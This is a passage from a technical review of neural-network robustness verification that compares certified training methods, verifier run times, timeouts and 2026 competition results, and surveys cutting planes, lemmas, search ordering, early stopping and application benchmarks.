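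Verification time is spent once for each image tested, but a loss of accuracy leads to more mistakes for as long as the network is used.

However, the trade-off between accuracy and verification time is not fixed. At 2/255, IBP-R has about 17 points more clean accuracy and 16 points more certified accuracy than the network trained with the stability loss. Part of the gain in certified accuracy comes from a better verifier with fifteen times the time limit. The verifier does not affect clean accuracy, so that gain must come from the training or the architecture. But methods that recover accuracy also tend to require more search during verification, and even on recent MTL-IBP networks, up to 14 percent of runs time out after 1,000 seconds.

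## Measurements over whole test sets of certifiably trained networks

The 14 percent figure comes from a measurement Konstantin Kaulen made for the 2026 competition. He trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues publish the counts. Three of the networks use CNN-7, the usual test case for certified training, which has five convolutional and two fully connected layers. The other three use a wider version, which in the experiments of Kaulen and colleagues has twice as many filters in every convolutional layer. TinyImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes, with four times as many pixels per image as CIFAR-10.

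| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Counterexamples | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 10.92% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 10.76% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 20.36% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 21.82% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 11.04% | 2.36% |
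| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 9.53% | 4.01% |

The counterexample column covers correctly classified images only. It follows from the other columns, because each of these images ends in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. (A misclassified image is its own counterexample, so it needs no search.)

Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (5 percent) timed out without a result. At 1,000 seconds each, they took 2.99 million seconds, or about 35 days on one machine. The wide network at 2/255 accounts for almost half of that time. Timeouts alone add 143 seconds to the mean time per image on this network and 13 seconds on each of the two networks at 8/255.

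All six networks come from one training method and one family of architectures, so the measurements cannot be used to work out how much faster they are to verify than clean or adversarially trained networks. The measurements also use one verifier in one configuration. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their study to avoid favouring any training method, but they point out that α,β-CROWN needs careful tuning to perform best. Some of the 2,994 runs might therefore finish with other settings. Each row describes a single network, and a second training run could give somewhat different counts.

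### The weight on the interval loss

De Palma and colleagues introduced MTL-IBP in 2024. Its training loss gives weight α to the interval loss and 1 − α to the attack loss. This weighted sum can be higher or lower than the true worst-case loss, so a network can have a low training loss without being provably robust on the training images.

With two classes, the loss at a margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). If the attack leaves a margin of 2 and the interval bound on the margin is −6, the two losses are 0.13 and 6.00. With α = 0.5 the total is 3.06, nearly all of it from the interval bound, so training mostly tightens the bounds. With α = 0.002 the total is 0.14, and the interval bound contributes only 9 percent of it. But if the bound falls to −500, its loss rises to 500, which adds 1.0 to the total even at this small weight. A small weight therefore allows loose interval bounds as long as they don't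 become enormous. The verifier then has to tighten them with better relaxations and splitting.

Kaulen and colleagues used an optimiser to tune α between 0.001 and 0.5. The settings they list have α at 0.001 or 0.002 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, about 0.001 for TinyImageNet, and between 0.2 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At 2/255, the tuning also roughly doubled the usual radius of the training attack, which shifts the emphasis further towards the attack loss.

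If Kaulen's six networks have similar weights, these choices would help explain the pattern of timeouts. The raw percentages understate how hard the TinyImageNet networks are to verify, because most of their images are misclassified or have counterexamples. The remaining images, which end in a proof or a timeout, are the ones that could still be robust. Of these, 9 and 19 percent time out on the two networks at 2/255, 8 and 12 percent on TinyImageNet, and 4 percent on both networks at 8/255. Verification is therefore slowest on the networks where interval bounds probably counted least in training.

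### Students of an adversarially trained teacher

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, keep the interval loss and replace the attack loss. They first train a teacher network with PGD. They then train a student with the same layers to match, on attacked inputs, the teacher's class probabilities on the unperturbed inputs. Their method, AD-CERT, mixes this objective with the interval loss using a weight α, as MTL-IBP does.

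As the weight fell from 0.05 to 0.0005 over eight settings, students trained on TinyImageNet gained both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply at the lowest weights. Since the students were still getting better at resisting attacks, the drop most likely happened because their robustness became harder for the verifier to prove.

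The paper also compares adversarial and certified training on the same architecture, CNN-7, with a current verifier, which is rare. Melis and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the first ten images for each teacher, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it did not prove any of them robust.

| Dataset and radius | Teacher: accuracy under attack | Teacher: images proved | Student: accuracy under attack | Student: certified accuracy |
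|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97% | 0 of 10 | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 0 of 10 | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 0 of 10 | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99% | 0 of 10 | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 0 of 10 | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The MNIST teacher at radius 0.1 is the clearest case. Attacks fail on 99 percent of its images, so nearly all of the ten runs must have timed out at 1,000 seconds. At that rate, the full test set would take close to 116 days. The student has the same layers and almost the same accuracy under attack, but the verifier proved 98.5 percent of its images robust. On CIFAR-10, making the student easier to verify lowers its clean accuracy to 9 points below the teacher's at radius 2/255 and 20 points below at 8/255.

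Melis and colleagues put the certified accuracy of every teacher at roughly zero, but ten images per teacher are too few to establish that. If a quarter of a teacher's images could be proved robust, all ten attempts would still fail about one time in eighteen. The same result on all five teachers makes chance a less likely explanation. Not every adversarially trained network has near-zero certified accuracy, though, since Wang and colleagues proved 44 percent of images robust on one trained for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

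### Less robust or only less provable

The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 has almost six points less certified accuracy than the standard one, but the counts of counterexamples do not indicate that it is less robust. It classifies 183 more images correctly and has 16 fewer counterexamples. It also has 576 fewer proofs, but its 775 additional timeouts more than account for them.

Counting the timeouts first as fragile and then as robust puts true robust accuracy between 66.04 and 72.62 percent for the standard network and between 60.28 and 74.61 percent for the wide one. The wide network's interval contains the other one completely, so either network may be the more robust. If the same share of timeouts is truly robust on both, the wide network is ahead when that share exceeds 74 percent:

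66.04 + 6.58p = 60.28 + 14.33p, which gives p = 0.74.

At 8/255 the intervals are much narrower, from 35.49 to 36.83 percent for the standard network and from 34.60 to 35.92 percent for the wide one. They still overlap slightly, so the measurement doesn't show which network is more robust.

Melis and colleagues found a similar split between robustness and provability in a more controlled comparison. They trained students with AD-CERT and with CC-DIST, an earlier method that also makes the student's internal features match the teacher's, using the same teacher, training program and verifier for both. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the CC-DIST student had higher accuracy under attack than the AD-CERT student (69.97 versus 68.38 percent) but lower certified accuracy (59.80 versus 65.20 percent). About 10 percent of images had neither a proof nor a successful attack with CC-DIST, compared with about 3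 percent with AD-CERT.

Width alone does not make a network slow to verify. Kaulen and colleagues verified networks with half and with twice the usual number of filters on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a limit of 300 seconds. The mean time per image rose with width from 14 to 21 seconds for SABR and from 2.5 to 4.7 seconds for plain IBP, but fell from 17 to 14 seconds for MTL-IBP. With a mean of 14 seconds, fewer than 5 percent of the runs on their wide MTL-IBP networks can have timed out. Kaulen's wide network must therefore be hard for another reason. Its clean accuracy of 85.37 percent is higher than that of any CNN-7 network they list for this radius, which suggests training settings that favour accuracy over tight bounds.

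### Comparing methods by accuracy and verification cost

Most papers on certified training report one network per method and benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues argue that this can't show which method is better, because each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy and each paper's authors choose which trade-off to report. Kaulen and colleagues compare Pareto fronts instead. A network is on a method's Pareto front if no other network from that method is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one.

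To find the fronts, they ran three searches of 100 training settings for each method and benchmark. Complete verification of every network would have taken too long, so they ranked networks by what interval bounds and CROWN could prove. They then removed near-duplicates from the resulting front and ran α,β-CROWN on the remaining networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

The fronts improve on most published results. At 2/255, one SABR network reached 81.96 percent clean and 64.11 percent certified accuracy, compared with 79.24 and 62.84 in the original publication. SABR tended to give the best clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the best certified accuracy at small radii, while at 8/255 the much older IBP was still on the joint front. These accuracies are somewhat inflated because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, as is customary. When they tuned on separate images for CIFAR-10, the fronts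 were worse at both radii.

The study also gives mean verification times per image, averaged over the networks on each front. The verifier ran on Nvidia H100 GPUs. The CROWN-IBP training method uses intervals for the hidden ranges and CROWN for the final bound.

| Dataset and radius | Time limit | MTL-IBP | SABR | CROWN-IBP | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1,000 s | 47 s | 52 s | 27 s | 7 s |
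| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1,000 s | 12 s | 16 s | 9 s | 14 s |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1,000 s | 37 s | 46 s | 15 s | 16 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 300 s | 55 s | 5 s | 27 s | 3 s |

At 47 seconds per image, verifying one network on a test set of 10,000 images takes five and a half days. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the listed MTL-IBP networks take longer to verify than the IBP networks, but they have higher clean accuracy and 63 to 65 percent certified accuracy, compared with 54 to 56 percent for IBP. On MNIST, the MTL-IBP networks took about 17 times as long to verify and were no more accurate, with a best certified accuracy of 93.7 percent, compared with 94.0 percent for IBP.

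Kaulen and colleagues conclude that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of raising time limits to collect a few more proofs. As evidence, they show that cutting the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds recovers nearly the same networks on the fronts. Total verification time at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. They describe this as a reduction of more than ten times, but the actual factors are about six and seven, and cutting a limit to a tenth can save at most a factor of ten. On TinyImageNet they needed a limit of 250 seconds, which roughly halved the verification time.

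The argument is convincing for comparing training methods, where only the order of the networks matters, but weaker for the search that produces the fronts. Kaulen and colleagues compared the ranking by CROWN with the ranking by complete verification, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For MTL-IBP, the correlation over ten networks was 0.98 at 8/255 but only 0.33 at 2/255. At the smaller radius, a search guided by CROWN may therefore discard networks that branch and bound could have proved robust on more images. A short time limit also doesn't help someone who needs a guarantee for one particular network, because certified accuracy still rises with the limit.

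### A benchmark drawn from the slow runs

Kaulen used the 60,000 runs to build a benchmark for the 2026 competition, called Challenging Certified Training. From the runs on each network, he drew two that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. The six networks give 60 instances, 18 of which had timed out. The competition allowed six hours in total, an average of 360 seconds per instance.

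| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| n2v | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The best verifier solved 63 percent of the instances, compared with 94 percent over all the benchmarks in the competition's main track. The 63 percent figure is a poor guide to typical images, because Kaulen deliberately drew 30 percent of the instances from the timeouts, which make up only 5 percent of the full measurement. α,β-CROWN had originally solved 42 of the 60 instances within 1,000 seconds, so at least four of those remained unsolved under the shorter limit.

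SuperSimple, which never splits, found as many counterexamples as the two leading verifiers but proved no instances. It ran on a machine without a graphics processor, so it may have run out of time on some instances that a bounding pass could prove. NeuralSAT, a branch-and-bound verifier that ran with a graphics processor, still proved 11 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN. On these networks, the number of instances proved within a few minutes depends heavily on the verifier.

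The results also give some evidence on whether the images that time out are robust. Only 12 of the 60 instances had originally taken 10 seconds or less. If α,β-CROWN solved all of these again, it also solved 26 slower ones, of which 15 to 26 were proofs, depending on how many of the 11 counterexamples were among the quick instances. Between 58 and 100 percent of the slower instances it solved were therefore robust. For the wide network at 2/255 to be the more robust of the pair, about 74 percent of its timeouts would have to be robust images, which is within that range. The 22 instances that α,β-CROWN left open may also contain a different share of robust images from the ones it solved, because an instance can time out either when attacks miss a counterexample or when a proof takes too long.

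## Experiments that change the verifier

A better verifier might have finished a run that timed out. Experiments that keep the networks fixed and change only the verifier show how often that happens. Some methods tighten the bounds or reuse earlier results so the search needs fewer subproblems, and others bound each subproblem faster. Both kinds can settle instances that older verifiers left undecided. Programs that predict timeouts and stop those runs early save time but leave the instances undecided.

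### Cutting planes

CROWN and its successors relax each ReLU unit separately, which leaves the relaxation gap that Salman and colleagues measured. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear constraint on several units together. It excludes combinations of values that the relaxation would otherwise allow but the network cannot produce, so proofs remain valid.

The worked example f(x) = 0.2 + p − 2q shows how much one cut can do. Here p = max(x, 0), q = max(x − 0.5, 0) and x lies between −1 and 1. Without a split, the best bound was −0.3. Let s be 1 if q is on and 0 if it is off. The mixed-integer encoding already contains the condition q ≤ 0.5s. If q is on, x is at least 0.5 and p equals q + 0.5. If q is off, q is 0 and p is at least 0. In both cases

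p ≥ q + 0.5s.

Since 0.5s is at least q, this cut gives p ≥ 2q and therefore f ≥ 0.2, the true minimum. This holds even when the relaxation lets s take any value between 0 and 1. In the network with 20 such pairs, adding 20 cuts would allow a proof without any splits, whereas the proof otherwise takes about two million subproblems.

Mixed-integer solvers generate cuts of this kind automatically, but they bound subproblems slowly. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces GCP-CROWN, which combines solver-generated cuts with bound propagation. A commercial solver with its branching switched off looks for cuts on the CPU. Branch and bound runs on the GPU at the same time and adds each cut as it arrives, with a multiplier like those β-CROWN uses for splits. The verifier works on the easiest subproblems first,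 so that the harder ones benefit from cuts that arrive later.

The table compares GCP-CROWN with β-CROWN on 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a one-hour limit. Both verifiers use a newer rule for choosing splits than the β-CROWN runs on Base described earlier.

| Network | Mean time, without and with cuts | Subproblems, without and with cuts | Timeouts, without and with cuts |
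|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 118 s, 4.1 s | 208,018, 2,581 | 3, 0 |
| Wide | 78 s, 3.0 s | 116,913, 2,095 | 2, 0 |
| Deep | 5.7 s, 3.9 s | 41, 111 | 0, 0 |

The mean time on Base fell by a factor of 29, mostly because GCP-CROWN took only minutes to settle the three properties that β-CROWN could not settle in an hour. Those three timeouts account for 108 of the 118 seconds in β-CROWN's mean. β-CROWN averaged about 10 seconds on the 97 properties it settled.

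On large networks, the solver may not return any cuts before time runs out. BICCOS, which Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, added to α,β-CROWN, takes its cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the subproblem in which units 1 and 3 are both off. No counterexample can have this combination, so the verifier may require

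s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1

in all other subproblems. This cut can exclude real inputs, but only ones that the verifier has already proved safe.

Such a cut doesn't help at first in the same search tree, because every other branch already has one of the two units on. BICCOS therefore drops the splits that contributed least to the bound and checks whether the proof still holds. If it holds with unit 3 off and unit 1 unrestricted, the cut becomes s₃ = 1 and also applies where unit 1 is on. Before the main search, BICCOS also grows several shallow trees with different splits, so that cuts from one tree can prune the others.

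Zhou and colleagues tested all three methods on seven networks, most of them adversarially trained, using 200 images for each network. The table shows certified accuracy for four of these networks, with a limit of 200 seconds per image. CNN-B is larger than CNN-A.

| Network | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
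| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% | 48.5% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.5% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5% | 49.0% | 54.5% | 65.0% |

Over all seven networks, β-CROWN left 110 of the 1,400 images with neither a proof nor a successful attack. GCP-CROWN left 77 and BICCOS left 42. But the mean time on the MNIST network rose from 3.5 seconds with β-CROWN to 13.4 seconds with BICCOS. The mean apparently covers only the images that each method proved, and the additional proofs are slow.

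The gains were smaller on two benchmarks with larger networks. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, BICCOS proved 125 instances and β-CROWN proved 119, out of at most 168 that could be true. On TinyImageNet, BICCOS proved 140 and β-CROWN proved 135, out of at most 157. Cuts from the commercial solver added no proofs on either benchmark.

### Conflict clauses and lookahead lemmas

As Ladner and colleagues describe, NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, learns from contradictions as SAT solvers do. It records each one as a clause, a logical rule about which ReLU units are on. For example, if the verifier has ruled out a counterexample with units 1 and 3 both off, it records the clause "unit 1 is on or unit 3 is on". It can then skip every later subproblem with both units off, and fix unit 3 as on wherever unit 1 is off. A BICCOS cut expresses the same rule as a linear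 condition, which can also tighten the bounds before either unit has been split.

Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, uses a similar method called PICID. When a subproblem is impossible, PICID computes multipliers that combine its conditions into a contradiction. These multipliers identify the splits responsible, so the clause can omit the others.

Clauses and cuts both reuse information that the search has already computed. The method in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) looks for such information in advance. It fixes each unstable unit first on and then off, and computes quick bounds for each case. In the worked example, fixing p off forces q off, so the method records the lemma "if p is off, q is off", which also means that p is on whenever q is on. If one state is impossible for a unit, the unit must always be in the other.

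A SAT solver then checks the splits of each new subproblem against all the lemmas, which takes almost no time compared with computing bounds. The lemmas also shorten clauses and cuts. If a cut excludes the combination "p off, q off, r on", the lemma makes "q off" redundant, so a shorter cut that excludes "p off, r on" is also valid.

Davis and Wu added their method to Marabou, which runs on ordinary processors, and allowed 20 minutes per instance. The number of proofs rose from 99 to 124 on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, from 102 to 137 (34 percent) on MNIST, and from 242 to 266 on a benchmark of text classifiers. However, Marabou found 21 fewer counterexamples on the text classifiers, which Davis and Wu attribute to chance, since the lemmas slightly change the order of the search.

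The effect on α,β-CROWN, which already used BICCOS, was much smaller. Each row covers 200 instances.

| Network | Proofs, without and with lemmas | Timeouts | Mean time per proof | Subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 91, 92 | 9, 8 | 5.1 s, 4.3 s | 2,447, 1,583 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 88, 90 | 18, 16 | 13.3 s, 10.1 s | 4,434, 2,713 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 95, 97 | 35, 33 | 17.9 s, 16.1 s | 9,096, 2,652 |
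| TinyImageNet | 131, 135 | 26, 22 | 31.0 s, 30.0 s | 1,684, 1,763 |

On CNN-B-Adv, the number of subproblems fell by 71 percent, but the time fell by only 10 percent. Deriving the lemmas took about 4 seconds per instance, which offset part of the gain. A graphics processor also bounds many subproblems at once, so removing some from a batch may save little time.

In these four benchmarks, PGD found 307 counterexamples before branch and bound started, and branch and bound found no more. Some of the instances that timed out may have counterexamples that PGD missed.

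### The order in which a verifier explores subproblems

A proof has to cover every subproblem, so their order doesn't affect its length unless they share cuts or clauses. A counterexample ends the run, so a verifier can save time by starting with the subproblems most likely to contain one. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, a verifier that ranks subproblems by how many splits produced them and how far their lower bounds fall below zero. The number of splits matters because each one tightens the relaxation, which makes a violation more likely to be genuine. A greedy version of Oliva always follows the ranking, while a second version sometimes picks a lower-ranked subproblem at random, doing so less often as the search goes on.

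The experiment covers 690 instances on two MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The greedy version solved 539 instances, while the same verifier without the ranking solved 276. The greedy version's largest speed-up was 81 times, and its median speed-up was 2.2 times. As expected, it was faster on instances with counterexamples, while proofs took about as long as before, so most of the additional solved instances must have ended in counterexamples.

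A strong attack might have found many of these without any search. The baseline tests only the candidate inputs that its bounding step produces. However, α,β-CROWN normally runs an attack, and it still failed to solve 255 instances that the greedy version of Oliva solved. For each image, the experimenters searched for a radius at which the baseline had to split. Counterexamples are often rare at such radii, which may explain why α,β-CROWN failed on those instances.

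An earlier method, ABONN, also prioritises subproblems that seem likely to contain a counterexample. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to divide its effort between promising and little-explored branches. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested it on 552 problems in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*. In a comparison on 34 instances with counterexamples, repeated runs of Oliva's randomised version solved many of the harder ones that ABONN did not. On one of these, ABONN found nothing even when allowed to run past the time limit. The gain is partly due to the extra computing time that the repeated runs used in total.

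### Graphics processors and mixed-integer solvers

A graphics processor can bound thousands of subproblems in one batch, because they all use the same matrix multiplications. The GCP-CROWN experiments also include a mixed-integer solver that runs on CPUs and uses tight ranges for the hidden units from α-CROWN. On Base, the solver took a mean of 336 seconds and β-CROWN took 118, with three timeouts each. Without the timeouts, the means are about 235 and 10 seconds, so β-CROWN was more than 20 times faster on the properties it settled. β-CROWN also examined 24 times as many subproblems.

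The faster verifier did not always settle more properties. On Wide, the mixed-integer solver settled all 100 properties, whereas β-CROWN left two open, because the solver's cuts made up for its slow bounding. On the larger, adversarially trained CNN-B-Adv, the solver proved only 27 percent of the images robust with a limit of 600 seconds per image, and β-CROWN proved 46.5 percent. On the smaller CNN-A-Adv, the solver proved slightly more images robust than β-CROWN, 46 percent compared with 44 percent.

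Earlier results on Base show that a large increase in speed can achieve little on its own. One verifier used the same splitting rule as the older linear-programming verifier but bounded subproblems with a method that runs well on graphics processors. It examined about 190 times as many subproblems as the older verifier and settled 80 of the 100 properties within an hour, compared with the older verifier's 64.

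Rankings of verifiers also depend on the hardware. In the Oliva experiments, which ran on a machine with eight processor cores and apparently no graphics processor, NeuralSAT solved 343 of the 690 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 307. On Kaulen's 2026 benchmark of certifiably trained networks, where both had graphics processors, α,β-CROWN solved nearly twice as many instances as NeuralSAT. The Oliva experiments therefore likely also underestimate α,β-CROWN relative to Oliva, which uses linear programs.

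### Stopping runs that are unlikely to finish

On difficult benchmarks, runs that time out take most of the total time. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) train a classifier to recognise these runs. Every 10 seconds, it estimates whether the verifier will finish within the 600-second limit, and it stops the run if its confidence in a timeout exceeds 99 percent. Its inputs include the current bounds, the result of the attack, the number of subproblems and the share already proved.

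The method reduced running time by 64 percent on average over three verifiers and eleven benchmarks. For α,β-CROWN, the published figures add up to a drop from 326 to 71 hours, while solved instances fell from 5,785 to 5,768. Users can lower the confidence threshold to save more time. At a threshold of 50 percent, the CIFAR-100 benchmark took 1 hour instead of 25, but α,β-CROWN lost 18 of its 361 results.

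Early stopping saved the most time where timeouts took up nearly all of the running time. On one clean CIFAR-10 network, 307 of 500 runs timed out, and those runs took 51.2 of the 51.7 hours. Early stopping saved 95 percent of the time on this network, but only 20 percent on a small clean MNIST network where almost every run finished. On three adversarially trained networks, it saved between 72 and 95 percent. The share of timeouts is therefore a better predictor of the saving than the training method is.

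These figures come from a simulation on recorded runs. Training the classifier required full-length runs on four-fifths of the instances, and the reported time appears to exclude them. Running four-fifths of a test set in full and saving 64 percent on the rest reduces the total time by only about 13 percent. The method is therefore more useful when the same classifier can serve many later instances.

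Early stopping does not make any proof faster. A stopped run returns "unknown", just as a timeout does, so the interval around true robust accuracy stays the same or widens slightly. The number of unstable units contributed little to the predictions of which runs would be slow, while the progress of the search contributed a lot. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that a verifier explores too little of the search tree in 600 seconds for the tree's maximum depth to matter.

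### Racing, settings and portfolios

Someone who only wants to find the most robust of several networks does not need to verify all of them on every image. A racing method drops a network as soon as the results so far show that it is unlikely to be the most robust. *Accelerating Adversarially Robust Model Selection for Deep Neural Networks via Racing* (König, Hoos and van Rijn, 2024) reports that racing reduced the total running time by a factor of 108 on MNIST and 42 on CIFAR-10, compared with verifying every network on the full test set. The method uses the margin on the unperturbed image as a quick estimate of how close the image is to being misclassified. It saves time by skipping runs and does not provide a more precise robust accuracy for the selected network.

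The choice of settings can matter more than a new algorithm. α,β-CROWN offers several kinds of bounds, cuts and splitting rules, and teams in the competition may supply their own settings for each benchmark. On CNN-B-Adv, Zhou and colleagues proved 109 of 200 images robust with BICCOS. Davis and Wu started from a version of α,β-CROWN with BICCOS that proved only 95, although they allowed 350 seconds per image instead of 200. Both papers report the same accuracy under attack, so they probably used the same images. The gap of 14 proofs is seven times the gain from lookahead lemmas. Davis and Wu may have run the verifier without growing several search trees, an option that Zhou and colleagues found made a large difference on this network.

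Automated configuration aims to find good settings without an expert. Zhou and colleagues include a simple form that turns solver cuts and multiple search trees on or off according to the size of the network and the problem. It achieved the highest certified accuracy on most of their networks. NeuralSAT's developers, by contrast, say their verifier needs no tuning.

A parallel portfolio runs several verifiers on the same instance and stops when one finishes. It can settle more instances than a single verifier because verifiers fail on different instances. In the Oliva experiments, NeuralSAT solved 30 instances that Oliva's greedy version did not, although NeuralSAT solved far fewer overall. Reported speed-ups from portfolios reach only about 1.5 times, and each additional verifier needs its own share of the hardware. At that speed-up, running two verifiers on equal machines uses a third more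 machine time in total than running one.

### A verifier written with a coding agent

Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, is evidence that developers can now quickly build a fast verifier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming, optimised slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Its developers call the branch-and-bound solver "maybe new", but the other techniques are established.

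The same two developers also entered nnenum, an older verifier, which came eleventh. The comparison isn't controlled, because nnenum took part in only half as many benchmarks as Vibecheck and ran on ordinary processors, without a graphics processor. Vibecheck's result suggests that much of the difference between verifiers comes from how well they implement and combine known methods.

It is also unclear whether a program's proofs are correct when people have not written it line by line. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. But it can detect a false proof only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample, so a good score is limited evidence of soundness.

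### Whether better verifiers escape exponential growth

If each split doubles the number of subproblems, a verifier that is 1,000 times faster can make only about ten more splits in every branch in the same time. Faster hardware therefore lets runs split deeper before they time out, but it does not change how quickly the time grows with depth.

Cuts and lemmas can slow the growth in work on some networks. In the example with 20 pairs, each added pair doubles the work without cuts but requires only one more cut with them. On Base, GCP-CROWN needed 81 times fewer subproblems than β-CROWN, which corresponds to about six fewer splits in every branch. The NP-completeness result implies that no such method can keep the work polynomial on every network unless P = NP.

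For trained networks, the experiments do not show whether cuts slow the growth in verification time as networks get wider or only delay it. To find out, researchers would have to run the old and new verifiers on increasingly wide networks trained the same way. The closest evidence is the pair of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in the BICCOS experiments. BICCOS left only 2 of 200 images undecided on CNN-A-Adv but 21 on the larger CNN-B-Adv, so size still mattered a great deal.

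### Gains by training method

Better verifiers have helped most on small and medium-sized networks, whether adversarially or certifiably trained. On the seven mostly adversarially trained networks, BICCOS settled 62 percent of the images that β-CROWN had left undecided. GCP-CROWN settled every property on Wide, Base and Deep. Kaulen, König and Hoos list a version of Wide as certifiably trained with a bound based on linear programming, and Base and Deep were probably trained the same way. The properties were hard despite the certified training, probably because the benchmark's designers chose the radii to make them hard.

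BICCOS settled only about 15 percent of the undecided instances on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, which were trained using a combination of adversarial training and CROWN-IBP. But these networks are also much larger than the others, so their size, rather than their training, may explain the smaller gain.

Few of the experiments on cuts include clean networks. At the usual radii, attacks end most runs on these networks before cuts could help. Bosman and colleagues found that clean networks also have long runs at smaller radii. Cuts might save as much time on those runs as they do on adversarially trained networks, but none of these experiments tests this.

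## Applications: which safety properties of deployed models can be verified in time

Most of the experiments so far tested whether an image classifier still gives the same label when every pixel may change a little. Engineers also need to verify other properties, such as that a controller always steers back to its target. The 2026 competition included several problems of this kind, and the table gives α,β-CROWN's results on eight of them, taken from Ladner and colleagues' published counts. The time limit shown is the average per instance.

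| Application | Inputs | Time limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 348 s | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Object detection (reduced YOLO) | 8,112 | 300 s | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Power-grid settings | 22–402 | 600 s | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Databases and video streaming | 1–308 | 111 s | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2–6 | about 90 s | 6 | 6 | 0 |
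| Stability of a quadrotor | 6 | about 27 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Text filters (safeNLP) | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

In the first seven rows, only 7 of 1,569 instances remained undecided. One reason is that the benchmark designers adapted the networks to suit the verifiers. They shrank the object detector and the transformers. They also used one larger network in place of a database index made of several small ones, because verifiers could not handle the switch between the small networks.

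### Aircraft maintenance, object detection and power grids

Collins Aerospace contributed three convolutional networks that predict the remaining useful life of a component, such as a bearing or an engine, from a series of sensor readings. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. Robustness properties limit how much the prediction can change when 2 to 16 inputs change by 5 to 40 percent. Monotonicity properties require the prediction to move in the right direction when inputs shift by 5 to 20 percent. "If-then" properties require the prediction to stay in a given range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

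Seven verifiers, including one that ran without a graphics processor, settled all 62 instances, so running time is not an obstacle at this size. But the robustness and monotonicity proofs hold only around points drawn from a test set, and the robustness proofs allow at most 16 inputs to change, out of 400 or more. These proofs also show only that predictions are consistent, so the predictions could still be wrong. The 17 counterexamples show that more than a quarter of the properties fail, so an engineer would have to repair the networks or decide that the requirements were too strict.

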